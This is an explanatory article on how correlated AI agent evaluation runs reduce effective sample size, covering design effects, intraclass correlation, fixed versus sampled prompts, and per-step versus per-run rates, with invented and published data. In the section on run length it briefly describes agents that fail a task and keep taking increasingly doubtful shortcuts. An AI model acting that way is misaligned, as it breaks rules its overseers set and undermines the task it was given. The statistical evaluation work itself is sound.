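# How much correlated AI agent runs can tell us about the probability of an event

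## Why a thousand runs may count as fifty

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many actions, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. People who build or oversee agents often want to know the probability that an agent finishes a task, breaks a rule or does something harmful. They usually estimate it by running the agent many times and counting how often the event occurs. Judging how far to trust the resulting percentage is harder, because attempts that have something in common tend to end alike, and a near-repeat of an earlier attempt adds less information than a fresh one. Statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades in household surveys and medical trials, and their standard correction needs little change to work on AI agent logs, provided the logs meet its conditions.

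A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, starting from a prompt (the written instruction). A *transcript* is the record of a run, and a *step* is one action or message within it. The *event* is the yes-or-no outcome the analyst counts, such as success or a rule violation. A *cluster* is a group of observations that tend to agree because they share a cause, such as all the runs on one prompt, all the runs one user starts, or all the steps of a single run. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial".

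A small invented dataset makes the arithmetic easy to check by hand. An agent receives ten prompts and makes ten runs on each. Prompt by prompt, the number of runs with an event is

0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 6, 9.

That makes 22 events in 100 runs, and an estimated event probability of p = 0.22.

### The binomial standard error and what it leaves out

The textbook measure of uncertainty for such an estimate is the binomial standard error, roughly the distance by which the estimate would typically miss the truth if someone repeated the whole exercise:

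sqrt(p(1−p)/n) = sqrt(0.22 × 0.78 / 100) = 0.041.

The term p(1−p) is the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome. Dividing it by the number of runs, n, is valid when the runs are independent, like tosses of a coin, where the result of one toss doesn't help predict the next.

The ten counts are very different from that. When a run had an event, on average 56 percent of the other nine runs on the same prompt had it too, compared with 13 percent when the run had no event. We can therefore learn a good deal about the other runs on a prompt from seeing just one.

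Anthropic notes that each task has its own success rate, which might be 90 percent on one task and 50 percent on another. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) splits the variation in agents' results into variation between tasks, because some are harder than others, and variation within a task, because the agent behaves inconsistently from one attempt to the next. The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ (rho), is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. At ρ = 0, two runs on the same task are no more alike than two runs on different tasks, and at ρ = 1, two runs on the same task always end the same way.

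The share of variance that lies between prompts, ρ, is also the correlation between two runs on the same prompt. Suppose that each prompt i has its own event rate pᵢ, and that runs on that prompt are independent once its rate is given. Two runs on prompt i then both have the event with probability pᵢ². Across prompts, the covariance of the two outcomes is the mean of pᵢ² minus p², which is the variance of the pᵢ. Dividing this by the total variance p(1−p) gives both the correlation between the runs and the share of variance between prompts. For the invented dataset, a standard analysis-of-variance estimate puts ρ at about 0.46.

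### Deriving the design effect

*A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) gives a covariance model that is enough to work out how this agreement affects the uncertainty of the pooled rate. Every observation has the same variance, σ². Two different observations have covariance ρσ² if they are in the same cluster and zero if they are not. The model also allows unequal weights, which aren't needed when every run counts the same.

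Let there be k clusters of m observations each, so that n = km. The estimated rate is the sum of the n outcomes divided by n, and a constant divisor comes out of a variance squared:

Var(rate) = Var(sum) / n².

The variance of a sum is the total of the covariances over all ordered pairs of its terms, including the pair that each term forms with itself. There are n² such pairs, and they fall into three groups:

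- Each of the n observations pairs with itself. The covariance of an outcome with itself is its variance, so this group contributes nσ².
- Each observation also pairs with the m−1 others in its own cluster. That makes n(m−1) pairs, which contribute n(m−1)ρσ².
- All remaining pairs join observations from different clusters and contribute nothing.

Adding up,

Var(sum) = nσ² + n(m−1)ρσ² = nσ² × [1 + (m−1)ρ],

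and dividing by n² gives

Var(rate) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m−1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance for independent observations, with σ² = p(1−p) for a yes-or-no event. The bracket is the *design effect*, the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if the same number of observations were independent. The invented dataset has 10,000 ordered pairs of runs, of which 100 pair a run with itself, 900 pair different runs on the same prompt, and 9,000 pair runs on different prompts. The binomial formula includes the 100 self-pairs but omits the 900 same-prompt pairs. At ρ = 0.46, those 900 pairs add 414σ² to the original 100σ², so the design effect is 514/100 = 5.14.

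A standard error is the square root of a variance, so here it grows by a factor of 2.27, the square root of the design effect. The binomial standard error of 0.041 becomes 0.094. Reporting 0.041 would overstate the precision of the estimate by more than a factor of two.

The same fact looks more intuitive as a sample size. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision:

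effective sample size = km / (1 + (m−1)ρ).

For the invented dataset this is 100/5.14, or about 19.5. An "independent" run here means a run on its own freshly drawn prompt, so the hundred runs on ten prompts estimate the event rate about as precisely as single runs on nineteen or twenty different prompts would.

### Origins in survey sampling

The survey statistician Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in 1965, according to Kalton, Brick and Lê in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter of a United Nations volume on household surveys. Kish was working on surveys that reduce travel costs by picking a limited number of districts and interviewing several households in each. Because neighbours resemble one another, these surveys are less precise than ones that spread the same number of interviews across the whole country. Agent evaluations often have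 a similar design, with many runs of each of a few prompts, because rerunning a prompt is easier than writing another good one.

The derivation does not depend on what the observations are, so the formula has been easy to apply elsewhere. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) applies it to texts that a language model has sorted into categories, where several texts come from the same writer. The outcome, whether the model classified the text correctly, is again a yes or a no, and the paper again multiplies the binomial variance by 1 + (m−1)ρ.

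### Where more runs stop helping

The two extreme values of ρ are a useful check. When ρ = 0 the bracket equals 1, the effective sample size is km, and the binomial formula was right all along. When ρ = 1 the bracket equals m and the effective sample size is k. Every prompt then produces the event either always or never, so the second run on a prompt is a copy of the first, and a hundred runs on ten prompts are worth ten. (A widely read introduction for medical researchers, Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, prints the design effect in this case as 1. That is a slip for m, and the effective sample size it gives, k, is correct.)

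The more important limit concerns m. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by m gives

effective sample size = k / (ρ + (1−ρ)/m).

As the number of runs per prompt grows, (1−ρ)/m shrinks towards zero and the effective sample size climbs towards k/ρ. It never gets past that value. For ten prompts and ρ = 0.46 the ceiling is 21.7, and most of the climb is over early:

| Runs per prompt | Total runs | Design effect | Effective sample size |
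|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.46 | 13.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 5.14 | 19.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 46.54 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 460.54 | 21.7 |

Going from a hundred runs to a thousand adds the equivalent of two independent runs, and going from a thousand to ten thousand adds about a fifth of one.

The ceiling comes from the variance of a single cluster's mean. *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation* (1998), a note in the medical journal *BMJ*, gives this as the variance between clusters plus 1/m times the variance within a cluster. Repeated runs shrink only the second term. With enough of them, the analyst knows the event rate of each of the ten prompts almost perfectly, but still has only ten prompts from which to judge what other prompts are like. In the invented dataset, infinitely many repeats would lower the standard error only from 0.094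 to 0.089.

The amount of information in a thousand runs therefore depends on how they are spread across prompts. At ρ = 0.46, a thousand runs on a thousand different prompts count as a thousand independent runs. Forty runs on each of 25 prompts count as about 53, and a hundred runs on each of ten prompts count as fewer than 22.

### Small correlations in large clusters

Survey statisticians mostly work with values of ρ much smaller than 0.46. Kalton and colleagues describe ρ as near zero for many variables, such as age and sex, and around 0.03 to 0.05 for others. They also mention an exception closer to the invented dataset. When people are asked whether they have access to a clinic in their village, everyone in the village gives the same answer, so ρ is high. It would be high for much the same reason if some prompts left an agent an opening to break a rule and others did not.

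Even a small ρ can greatly reduce the effective sample size, because the design effect, 1 + (m−1)ρ, multiplies ρ by the number of other runs on the same prompt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a paper on tests that try to provoke an AI system into misbehaving, gives two examples with ρ = 0.1, a correlation too weak to notice by reading transcripts. With ten observations per cluster, the design effect is 1.9. With 25, it is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the effective sample size is only about 29 percent of the nominal one.

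Medical researchers learned to watch for this in trials that assign treatments to whole practices rather than individual patients. Killip and colleagues work through a trial in which four physicians recruit 32 patients each. The planners had calculated that 128 patients would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect they were looking for. With ρ at only 0.017, the design effect is 1.53, so the 128 patients count as 84 and the chance of detection falls to 61 percent. In a similar example from the *BMJ* note, with ρ = 0.019 and 50 patients per practice, the trial needs almost twice as many patients as one that assigns them individually.

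Effective sample size also depends on the question. In *The Exceedance Design Effect*, Noonan (2026) studied a collection of documents in which the same 1,000 rows carried about as much information as 217 independent observations for the median score, and 621 for the 95th percentile. For a yes-or-no event, the effective sample size depends on how strongly outcomes for that event are correlated within a cluster. For example, an agent's success rate may vary enormously between prompts while its rate of leaking a password hardly varies. The same hundred runs then count as few independent runs for estimating the success rate, but nearly a hundred for estimating the leak rate.

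### The conditions behind the formula

Kalton and colleagues derive 1 + (m−1)ρ for an idealised survey. The population consists of many clusters of equal size. The surveyor randomly selects a small fraction of the clusters, then randomly selects the same number of households from each. In the equivalent agent evaluation, the evaluator randomly selects k prompts from a large pool and runs each one exactly m times.

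The requirement of equal numbers of runs is less of a problem, because a weighted average can replace m when clusters differ in size. Random selection from a large pool matters more, because differences between prompts widen the uncertainty only when another draw could have produced other prompts with other event rates. Someone who wants the event rate on only these ten prompts doesn't need to allow for that extra uncertainty.

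## Deciding which probability is wanted, and whether the correction applies

Whether the design effect of 5.14 applies to the hundred runs in the invented dataset depends on the *target probability*, the exact quantity someone wants to estimate, including which prompts and agents it covers and whether it is per run or per step. The correction is right for estimating how often the event occurs on prompts like the ten in the dataset. If only those ten prompts matter, both the correction and the binomial formula are wrong, and the binomial formula gives a standard error that is too large.

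When all runs come from one agent or one set of prompts, whether the correction applies therefore depends on the target. A claim about only that agent needs no correction for using a single agent. Likewise, a claim about only those prompts, which are then called a *fixed prompt set*, needs no correction for using a single set. A claim that extends to agents or prompts outside the log does need a correction, and in some cases it can't be calculated from the log.

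| Target probability | Variance, as a multiple of the binomial variance | Standard error, invented data |
|---|---|---|
| This agent on exactly these ten prompts | 1 − ρ | 0.031 |
| This agent on prompts like these | 1 + (m−1)ρ | 0.096 |
| Agents like this one | unknown when the log has one agent | none available |
| This agent on a single prompt | 1, using that prompt's own rate | 0.14 for the prompt with 3 events in 10 |

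The binomial formula gives 0.041 for the pooled rate, which matches neither of the first two rows.

### Exactly these prompts

Suppose a developer runs the same ten prompts on every new version of an agent and wants the current version's event rate on them. If the developer repeated the exercise, the prompts would stay the same and only the outcomes of individual runs would change. Each prompt i has a fixed event rate pᵢ, and the average of m independent runs on it has variance pᵢ(1−pᵢ)/m. The pooled rate is the average of k such averages, so

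Var(rate) = (1/k²) × sum of pᵢ(1−pᵢ)/m = (1/n) × mean of pᵢ(1−pᵢ).

The mean of pᵢ(1−pᵢ) is p minus the mean of pᵢ². The mean of pᵢ² is p² plus the variance of the pᵢ, and that variance is ρp(1−p), because ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. Substituting,

mean of pᵢ(1−pᵢ) = p − p² − ρp(1−p) = p(1−p)(1−ρ),

and therefore

Var(rate) = [p(1−p)/n] × (1−ρ).

Correlated runs can give a more precise answer than independent ones. The binomial formula describes a procedure in which each run's prompt is drawn at random, so a batch of a hundred could by luck contain fifteen runs on the worst prompt and only five on a harmless one. The developer removes that source of luck by giving each prompt exactly ten runs. With ρ = 0.46, the variance is 54 percent of the binomial variance, so for this purpose the hundred runs are as precise as about 185 independent runs.

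The standard error can be computed directly from the counts as √[(1/k²) Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/(m − 1)], where p̂ᵢ is the observed rate on prompt i. For the invented data this gives 0.031. The standard error keeps falling as repeats are added, and a thousand runs on each of the ten prompts would bring it down to about 0.003.

### Prompts like these

If the claim is about a wider family of prompts, repeating the exercise would mean drawing ten new prompts, and the pᵢ would change as well. That adds the variance of the average of k prompt rates, which is ρp(1−p)/k:

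Var(rate) = ρp(1−p)/k + (1−ρ)p(1−p)/n.

Since n = km, the first term equals mρp(1−p)/n, and the sum is the binomial variance times the design effect, 1 + (m−1)ρ. The variances for the two targets differ only in the between-prompt term, which appears just in the second.

An analyst can also calculate the standard error without ρ, by dividing the standard deviation of the ten observed prompt rates, 0.305, by the square root of ten. This gives 0.096, compared with 0.094 from applying the design effect to the binomial standard error. The second figure is slightly lower because p(1−p), when calculated from an estimated rate, is on average too low by the variance of that estimate, an error the direct calculation avoids.

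Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on real models in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They ran 16 language models on 99 recent programming problems, five times per problem, and used an automatic judge to check whether each program passed. Treating a model's 495 runs as one binomial sample gave an interval that was typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the 99 problems tested. The median ρ was 0.744, at which the two variance factors predict ratios of 1.99 and 1.98, close to those measured.

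*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), an official publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction. It calls performance on a fixed benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark "generalized accuracy". NIST's announcement, *New Report*, applies this distinction to a common shortcut, in which an evaluator takes one score per question and divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. The resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. This follows from the formulas above, because with m = 1 the factor 1 + (m−1)ρ is 1, while 1−ρ is still below 1.

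The choice of target can change a ranking. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly on the benchmark questions even when there is too little evidence that they differ on similar questions. When Zhou and colleagues used intervals suited to new problems, they could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking at the 95 percent level. NIST lets evaluators choose the target but asks them to state it.

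### A single prompt

Now suppose someone takes the prompt that had three events in ten runs and runs it a thousand times. If the rate stays near 0.3, the standard error is about 0.014. The ordinary binomial formula is correct here because every run uses the same prompt and so has the same event rate, provided that nothing else, such as a shared random seed, links the runs.

The thousand runs give a precise answer about that prompt. In the invented data, the prompt rates have a standard deviation of about 0.29 once we subtract the part due to chance. Someone who used one prompt's rate as an estimate for all such prompts would typically be off by about 0.29, twenty times the standard error they had calculated. They couldn't discover this from their log, because an estimate of the variance between prompts divides by k−1, which is zero when there is only one prompt.

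Using only one prompt also makes the result harder to interpret. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, by Wells and Windschitl, points out that using too few stimuli (the words, pictures or stories that participants respond to) can threaten an experiment's construct validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to. Suppose an agent leaks a password in 30 percent of runs on one prompt. The cause could be a general weakness in how it handles secrets, or the fact that this prompt mentions the password in its first line. Repeating the prompt doesn't help distinguish these explanations, but running a few differently worded prompts might.

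### Agents like this one

The same difficulty arises one level up when a log contains one agent and the claim is about others: next month's version, say, or agents from other developers. Suppose each agent of the relevant kind has its own event rate across prompts, and these rates have variance τ². An estimate from one agent then has variance

Var(rate) = τ² + [p(1−p)/n] × [1 + (m−1)ρ].

The second term is the variance for new prompts, which we can estimate from the log. The log contains no information about τ². If we treat the agent as the cluster, we have one cluster of a hundred runs and a design effect of 1 + 99ρ, where ρ now means the correlation between runs of the same agent. Estimating that correlation takes at least two agents. Statistical software doesn't get around this. With a single cluster, the deviations from the mean add up to zero by construction, so a standard error clustered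 by agent comes out as zero or as an error message.

An analyst can still assume a value for the standard deviation of event rates across agents. For the invented data, assuming 0.05 would raise the standard error from 0.096 to 0.109, and assuming 0.10 would raise it to 0.139. Comparing such values is a reasonable way to show how much the answer depends on the assumption, but the increase in the standard error comes from the assumption and not from the runs.

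Differences between models can be large. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, wording the request in ten ways and collecting 100 answers from each model for each wording. The choice of model accounted for 41 percent of the variance in how original the ideas were, and the wording for 36 percent. For the number of ideas, the figures were 51 percent and 4 percent. A log from only one of these models would have left out the largest source of variation in both cases.

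These were scores for creative answers, and most of the models came from different developers, so the percentages don't apply to successive versions of one agent running tasks. They are still a reason to check whether τ² is small rather than assume it. Someone who can't test several agents can limit the claim to the agent they tested, and then τ² isn't needed.

### Are the prompts really a sample?

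Psychologists have argued for about sixty years over when to treat the items in an experiment as a sample. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, illustrates the issue with two possible titles for one study. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and in the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Nearly every researcher would prefer the second title, but it is a claim about thousands of words that nobody tested.

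The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman raised the problem in 1964, and Herbert Clark gave it its usual name in a 1973 paper, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. The fallacy is to analyse the items as though they were the only ones of interest and then draw a conclusion about items in general. Judd, Westfall and Kenny showed in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) that analyses which ignore the sampling of stimuli, or of participants, can be substantially biased, and recommended models that treat both as random. For an agent evaluation, the equivalent mistake is to report "the agent breaks rules in 22 percent of runs, with a standard error of 3 points" when the 3 points are valid only for the ten prompts tested.

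The reason to treat prompts as random is that people seldom care about the particular prompts and want to know what will happen when users bring their own tasks. Treating prompts as fixed is most justified when people care about the prompt set itself, as in the developer's repeated test or a contract that requires an agent to pass a named list of tasks. A fixed analysis is valid in those cases, and the larger standard error from treating prompts as random could hide a real change from one version to the next.

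A more awkward objection to the random reading is that hardly anyone draws stimuli at random. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn and his co-authors (2025) argue that experimenters should choose stimuli to rule out other explanations of a result, and should look at the results for each stimulus rather than only at a more sophisticated average. In one study they reanalysed, people judged when it was acceptable to reveal someone's secret. The average over 20 scenarios showed a clear effect, but nearly half the scenarios showed none.

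The events in the invented data are also spread unevenly across prompts. Two of the ten prompts produced 15 of the 22 events and four produced none, so the overall rate of 22 percent doesn't describe any prompt particularly well. Anyone reporting such a rate should include the count for each prompt, whichever standard error they choose.

The objection about random selection also applies to measured data. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems on a website, and they call it an idealisation to treat these as a sample from a larger population. The standard error for new prompts is still the better one for a claim about new prompts, because it at least includes the variation among the prompts tested. But it doesn't correct for a biased choice of prompts. If a tester writes the ten nastiest prompts they can think of, the average over those prompts will be too high for ordinary use,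 and no standard error measures how much too high it is.

### What the data cannot decide

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) argues that whether to cluster depends on how the researcher sampled the observations and assigned any treatment. It advises against calculating standard errors with and without the clustering correction and reporting the larger one. Correlation within clusters does not by itself create a need for the correction, and applying it unnecessarily can make intervals far too wide.

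Their simplest example is the average of a random sample from a population. If every person had the same chance of selection, independently of the others, the ordinary standard error is right, even if people in the same region resemble one another.

Suppose a company has a million agent runs from last month, and an analyst checks 1,000 of them, picked at random, to estimate the share of all the runs that contain a rule violation. Even if a few users account for many of the violations, the correction isn't needed, because the analyst sampled individual runs. It would be needed if the analyst had instead picked 50 users and checked 20 runs from each. It would also be needed for a claim about next month's users, because last month's users would then be used to represent other users.

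Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in an earlier version of the paper, tested this by simulation. They built a population of ten million units in 100 clusters, all of which could be sampled, and drew 10,000 random samples, each containing one percent of the units. Intervals based on ordinary standard errors contained the true value 95 percent of the time, as they should. Clustered standard errors were about seven times larger, and their intervals contained the true value every time. If the 100 clusters had been drawn at random from a thousand, the clustered standard errors would have been correct. An analyst cannot tell from the sample which case applies, and so has to know how the data were generated.

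In an experiment, whether the correction applies also depends on how the treatment is assigned. Suppose a team tests whether a safety monitor reduces violations by switching it on for every run of some prompts and off for every run of the others. The comparison then depends on which prompts ended up in which group, so the team needs the clustered standard error even if it sampled the runs completely at random.

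Between a fixed prompt set and a handful of prompts from an endless supply there is a middle case, in which the prompts make up a sizeable part of a finite pool. In the 2017 formula, the term for clustered sampling carries a factor of one minus the fraction of clusters sampled. Survey statisticians use the same factor for an average. If a pool contains K prompts and the evaluator draws k of them at random,

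Var(rate) = (1 − k/K) × (variance between prompts)/k + (variance within prompts)/n.

For the invented data, the standard error is 0.031 if the pool contains only the ten prompts used, 0.072 if it contains twenty, and 0.096 if it is very large. The differences can also be large in economics. Abadie and colleagues estimated the link between college attendance and earnings from a census sample of 2.6 million people covering every US state. The ordinary standard error was 0.0012, the one clustered by state was 0.0269, and the one from the method they propose for such data was 0.0035.

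### Per step or per run

A target probability also needs a unit. Take ten runs (a separate example from the ten prompts). Nine have 10 steps each and no event, and the tenth has 410 steps, 41 of which are events. There are three defensible answers to "how often does the event happen?":

- 41 of 500 steps, or 8.2 percent.
- An average of the ten runs' own step rates, nine of which are 0 and one 10 percent, or 1 percent.
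- One run in ten with at least one event, or 10 percent.

The first two differ because pooling the steps gives each run a weight proportional to its length. In general,

pooled step rate = average run rate + (covariance of run length and run rate) / (average run length).

The average length here is 50 steps and the covariance is 3.6, so the pooled rate is 0.01 + 3.6/50 = 0.082. If length were unrelated to the rate, the covariance would be zero and the pooled rate would also be 0.01.

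The length of an agent's run is often linked to its outcome. An agent that can't solve a task may keep trying and take increasingly doubtful shortcuts, while one that succeeds early stops. Longer runs also give an event more chances to occur. If each step independently had a 1 percent chance of an event, a 10-step run would have at least one event 9.6 percent of the time, and a 410-step run 98 percent of the time. A per-run rate therefore means little without the limit on how many steps a run may take.

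Which figure to use depends on who needs it. A team that reviews flagged actions needs the per-step rate to plan its workload. A customer handing over a task needs the probability that the run will contain a violation. The average of the rates within each run weights runs equally regardless of length, so it describes the typical run better than the typical step. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to define the unit of analysis in advance, which is especially sensible when the choice can change the answer from 1 percent to 10 percent.

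A rate can be measured per step even when the independent units are runs. Ten runs with 500 steps in total produced 41 events, a rate of 8.2 percent per step. All 41 events came from one run, and without it the estimate would be zero. The binomial formula gives a standard error of 1.2 points, which is too small because the formula treats the steps as 500 independent observations when there are only ten runs.

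A failure rate published for one unit, such as prompts, can be useless for finding the rate for another, such as responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examines a historical example, the model card for Claude 2, a language model that Anthropic released in 2023. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts, and on four of them it gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2 percent of prompts, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. On one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were harmful.

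If a single bad response was enough to flag a prompt, one of the four flagged prompts contributed two or three bad responses, and each of the other three contributed between one and five. The total could then be anywhere from 5 to 18, or between 0.3 and 1.1 percent of responses. The per-response rate matters for deployment because users receive responses, but readers can't calculate it from the card without one more number.

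Trials are harder to count when a tester adapts. In a red-team test, an expert may send a hundred probes and base each on the reply to the one before. A promising reply at probe 30 shapes the next seventy, and an unlucky opening can waste the whole session, so the probes don't share a common event rate and their outcomes aren't independent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* therefore treats the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial starts again with a different tester or random seed and carries nothing over from the first. If five such campaigns, each with a hundred probes, produce one success in total, the result for that method of attack is one success in five trials. Reporting it as one in 500 would make the system look a hundred times safer than the evidence supports.

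## Measuring how alike runs of the same prompt are

The design effect depends on ρ, which analysts usually have to estimate from the same runs whose correlation they want to correct for. Observed event rates differ between prompts partly by chance. Even if every prompt in the invented dataset had a true rate of 22 percent, ten runs on each would still give unequal counts. An estimate of ρ therefore has to separate real differences between prompts from chance differences.

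### Analysis of variance

The standard method compares two quantities called mean squares. One measures how much the prompt rates differ from the overall rate, and the other how much runs on the same prompt differ from each other:

MSB = m × Σ(p̂ᵢ − p̂)² / (k−1)

MSW = m × Σ p̂ᵢ(1−p̂ᵢ) / (k(m−1))

In the invented data, the squared deviations of the ten rates add up to 0.836, so the between-prompt mean square (MSB) is 10 × 0.836/9 = 0.929. The terms p̂ᵢ(1−p̂ᵢ) add up to 0.88, so the within-prompt mean square (MSW) is 10 × 0.88/90 = 0.098.

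If all prompts had the same event rate, the two mean squares would be about equal. Here the first is 9.5 times the second. On average, MSB equals the within-prompt variance plus m times the between-prompt variance, so we can estimate the between-prompt variance as (MSB − MSW)/m, or 0.083. Dividing this by the sum of the two variances gives

ρ = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (m−1)MSW) = 0.831/1.809 = 0.46.

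When prompts have different numbers of runs mᵢ, the value (n − Σmᵢ²/n)/(k−1) replaces m. The estimate is negative when the counts are more even than chance would make them, and analysts then usually set it to zero.

Statisticians developed this estimator for continuous measurements, but it also performs well for yes-or-no outcomes, according to *Neighborhood clustering of non-communicable diseases*, a study of health in Tanzania. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* notes that the estimator's results tend to be slightly too low. *Large-scale survey of prion protein genetic variability in scrapie disease-free goats* uses a shortcut that reduces to 1 − MSW/(p(1−p)) when clusters are the same size. The shortcut gives 0.43 for the invented data.

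### The beta-binomial model

Another approach is to model the prompt rates themselves. The beta-binomial model assumes that each prompt's event rate comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Given its rate, each run on the prompt is an independent coin toss. The probability of x events in m runs is then

P(x) = C(m, x) × B(x+α, m−x+β) / B(α, β),

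where C(m, x) counts the ways to choose x runs out of m, and B is the beta function, which most statistical software provides. An analyst multiplies these probabilities over all prompts and finds the α and β that make the product largest. Chatfield and Farewell (2021), in *Understanding between-cluster variation in prevalence*, give the conversion to the quantities of interest: the mean event rate is α/(α+β), and ρ is 1/(1+α+β).

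For the invented data, the best fit is α = 0.35 and β = 1.21, which gives a mean rate of 0.225 and ρ = 0.39. The effective sample size is then about 22, compared with 19.5 from the analysis of variance. Unlike the mean squares, the fitted model also predicts how many prompts will have no event in ten runs, which can be checked against the data. It predicts 42 percent, and four of the ten prompts had none. However, the model assumes a shape for the distribution, and ten prompts are too few to test that assumption well.

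### Few prompts give a vague ρ

Having only ten prompts matters more than the choice between 0.46, 0.43 and 0.39. If we drop the prompt with nine events and repeat the analysis of variance on the other nine prompts, ρ falls from 0.46 to 0.24. The beta-binomial fit gives an approximate 95 percent interval of 0.16 to 0.68, so the hundred runs could hold as much information as 41 independent runs or as little as 14.

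More runs on the same prompts help only up to a point. For normally distributed data with many clusters, the standard error of the estimated ρ is approximately

(1−ρ) × (1+(m−1)ρ) × √(2/(m(m−1)(k−1))).

As m grows, the standard error approaches ρ(1−ρ)√(2/(k−1)), so only adding prompts can reduce it further. At ρ = 0.5, a standard error of 0.03 requires about 140 prompts, even with many runs of each. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?*, which gives guidance on medical trials that randomise whole clusters, likewise warns that estimates of ρ are often very imprecise with few clusters.

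How much runs of the same task vary can also change when an evaluation is repeated. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that the results of Anthropic's Sonnet model on 87 tasks had a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so ρ was 0.78. Results varied across repeats on 25 percent of those tasks. A second campaign used the same configuration on 50 of the 87 tasks, and results varied on 46 percent of the 50.

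### Recovering ρ from a published table

Many papers publish no counts per task, only the average score and its standard deviation over several passes through a benchmark. That can be enough for a rough value of ρ. Suppose each pass runs all N tasks once. This is the fixed-prompt case, with variance p(1−p)(1−ρ)/N for a single pass. Setting it equal to the square of the published standard deviation, SD, and solving for ρ gives

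ρ ≈ 1 − N × SD² / (p(1−p)).

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) provides a large dataset to try this on. The researchers tested three language models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent repairs real software and automated tests check the result. They ran each model in two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and at two temperatures, which control how randomly the model picks its words. Ten passes through the tasks for each of the 12 configurations produced 60,000 runs.

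One configuration, the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4 percent of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between passes. The formula gives

ρ ≈ 1 − 500 × 0.015² / (0.344 × 0.656) = 0.50.

Another configuration, the model Devstral-2 in the nano-agent scaffold, solved 63.5 percent of tasks with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which gives ρ ≈ 0.74. Bjarnason and colleagues don't report these values of ρ, which are calculated from their published averages and standard deviations. At these values, the 5,000 runs of each configuration are worth about 910 and 650 independent runs, respectively, for estimating success on similar new tasks.

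These values are rough because each standard deviation comes from only ten passes. The 95 percent interval for each standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the published value, and the formula squares the standard deviation, so ρ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.76 for the first configuration and from 0.13 to 0.88 for the second. Across all 12 configurations, the formula gives values from 0.07 to 0.82, with an average of 0.51. The average is more reliable than any single value, and the extremes may be mostly noise.

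Success rates over repeated attempts provide a better check. The probability that two attempts at a task both succeed is p² + ρp(1−p), so we can calculate ρ directly when a paper reports it. Bjarnason and colleagues report rates for five attempts, from which we can find ρ by assuming that success probabilities across tasks follow a beta distribution. For DeepSWE-preview, all five attempts succeed on 15.5 percent of tasks, which gives a ρ of 0.56, and at least one succeeds on 52.9 percent, which gives 0.62. For Devstral-2, the rates are 49.1 and 76.2 percent, which give 0.71 and 0.73. DeepSWE-preview's ρ is therefore probably nearer 0.6 than 0.5, while the results for Devstral-2 are consistent with the earlier value.

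The formula also requires the tasks in a pass to be independent of each other. If a slow server or a shared random seed makes a whole pass better or worse, the standard deviation grows and the recovered ρ is too low.

Reading the transcripts can't replace these calculations. When DeepSWE-preview ran in nano-agent at its usual temperature, two runs on the same task had typically diverged by the fifth token (a word or part of a word). Runs that diverge this early can still tend to succeed or fail together, because the task is equally hard for all of them.

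### Direct measurements on agents

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* measured ρ on two benchmarks with many more repeats, usually 64 runs per question. GAIA has 165 questions that require reasoning and tool use at three levels of difficulty. FRAMES tests whether an agent can combine facts from several documents, and the researchers used a random sample of 50 of its questions. On GAIA, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The abstract gives a range of 0.50 to 0.71 for FRAMES, but the results also include a value of 0.74 for GPT-4o with web search.

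The table below gives the full GAIA results for two OpenAI models with web search. The last column applies the design effect to the published ρ.

| Level and model | Questions | Runs | Success rate | ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, GPT-4o | 53 | 3,392 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 93 |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 53 | 3,392 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 68 |
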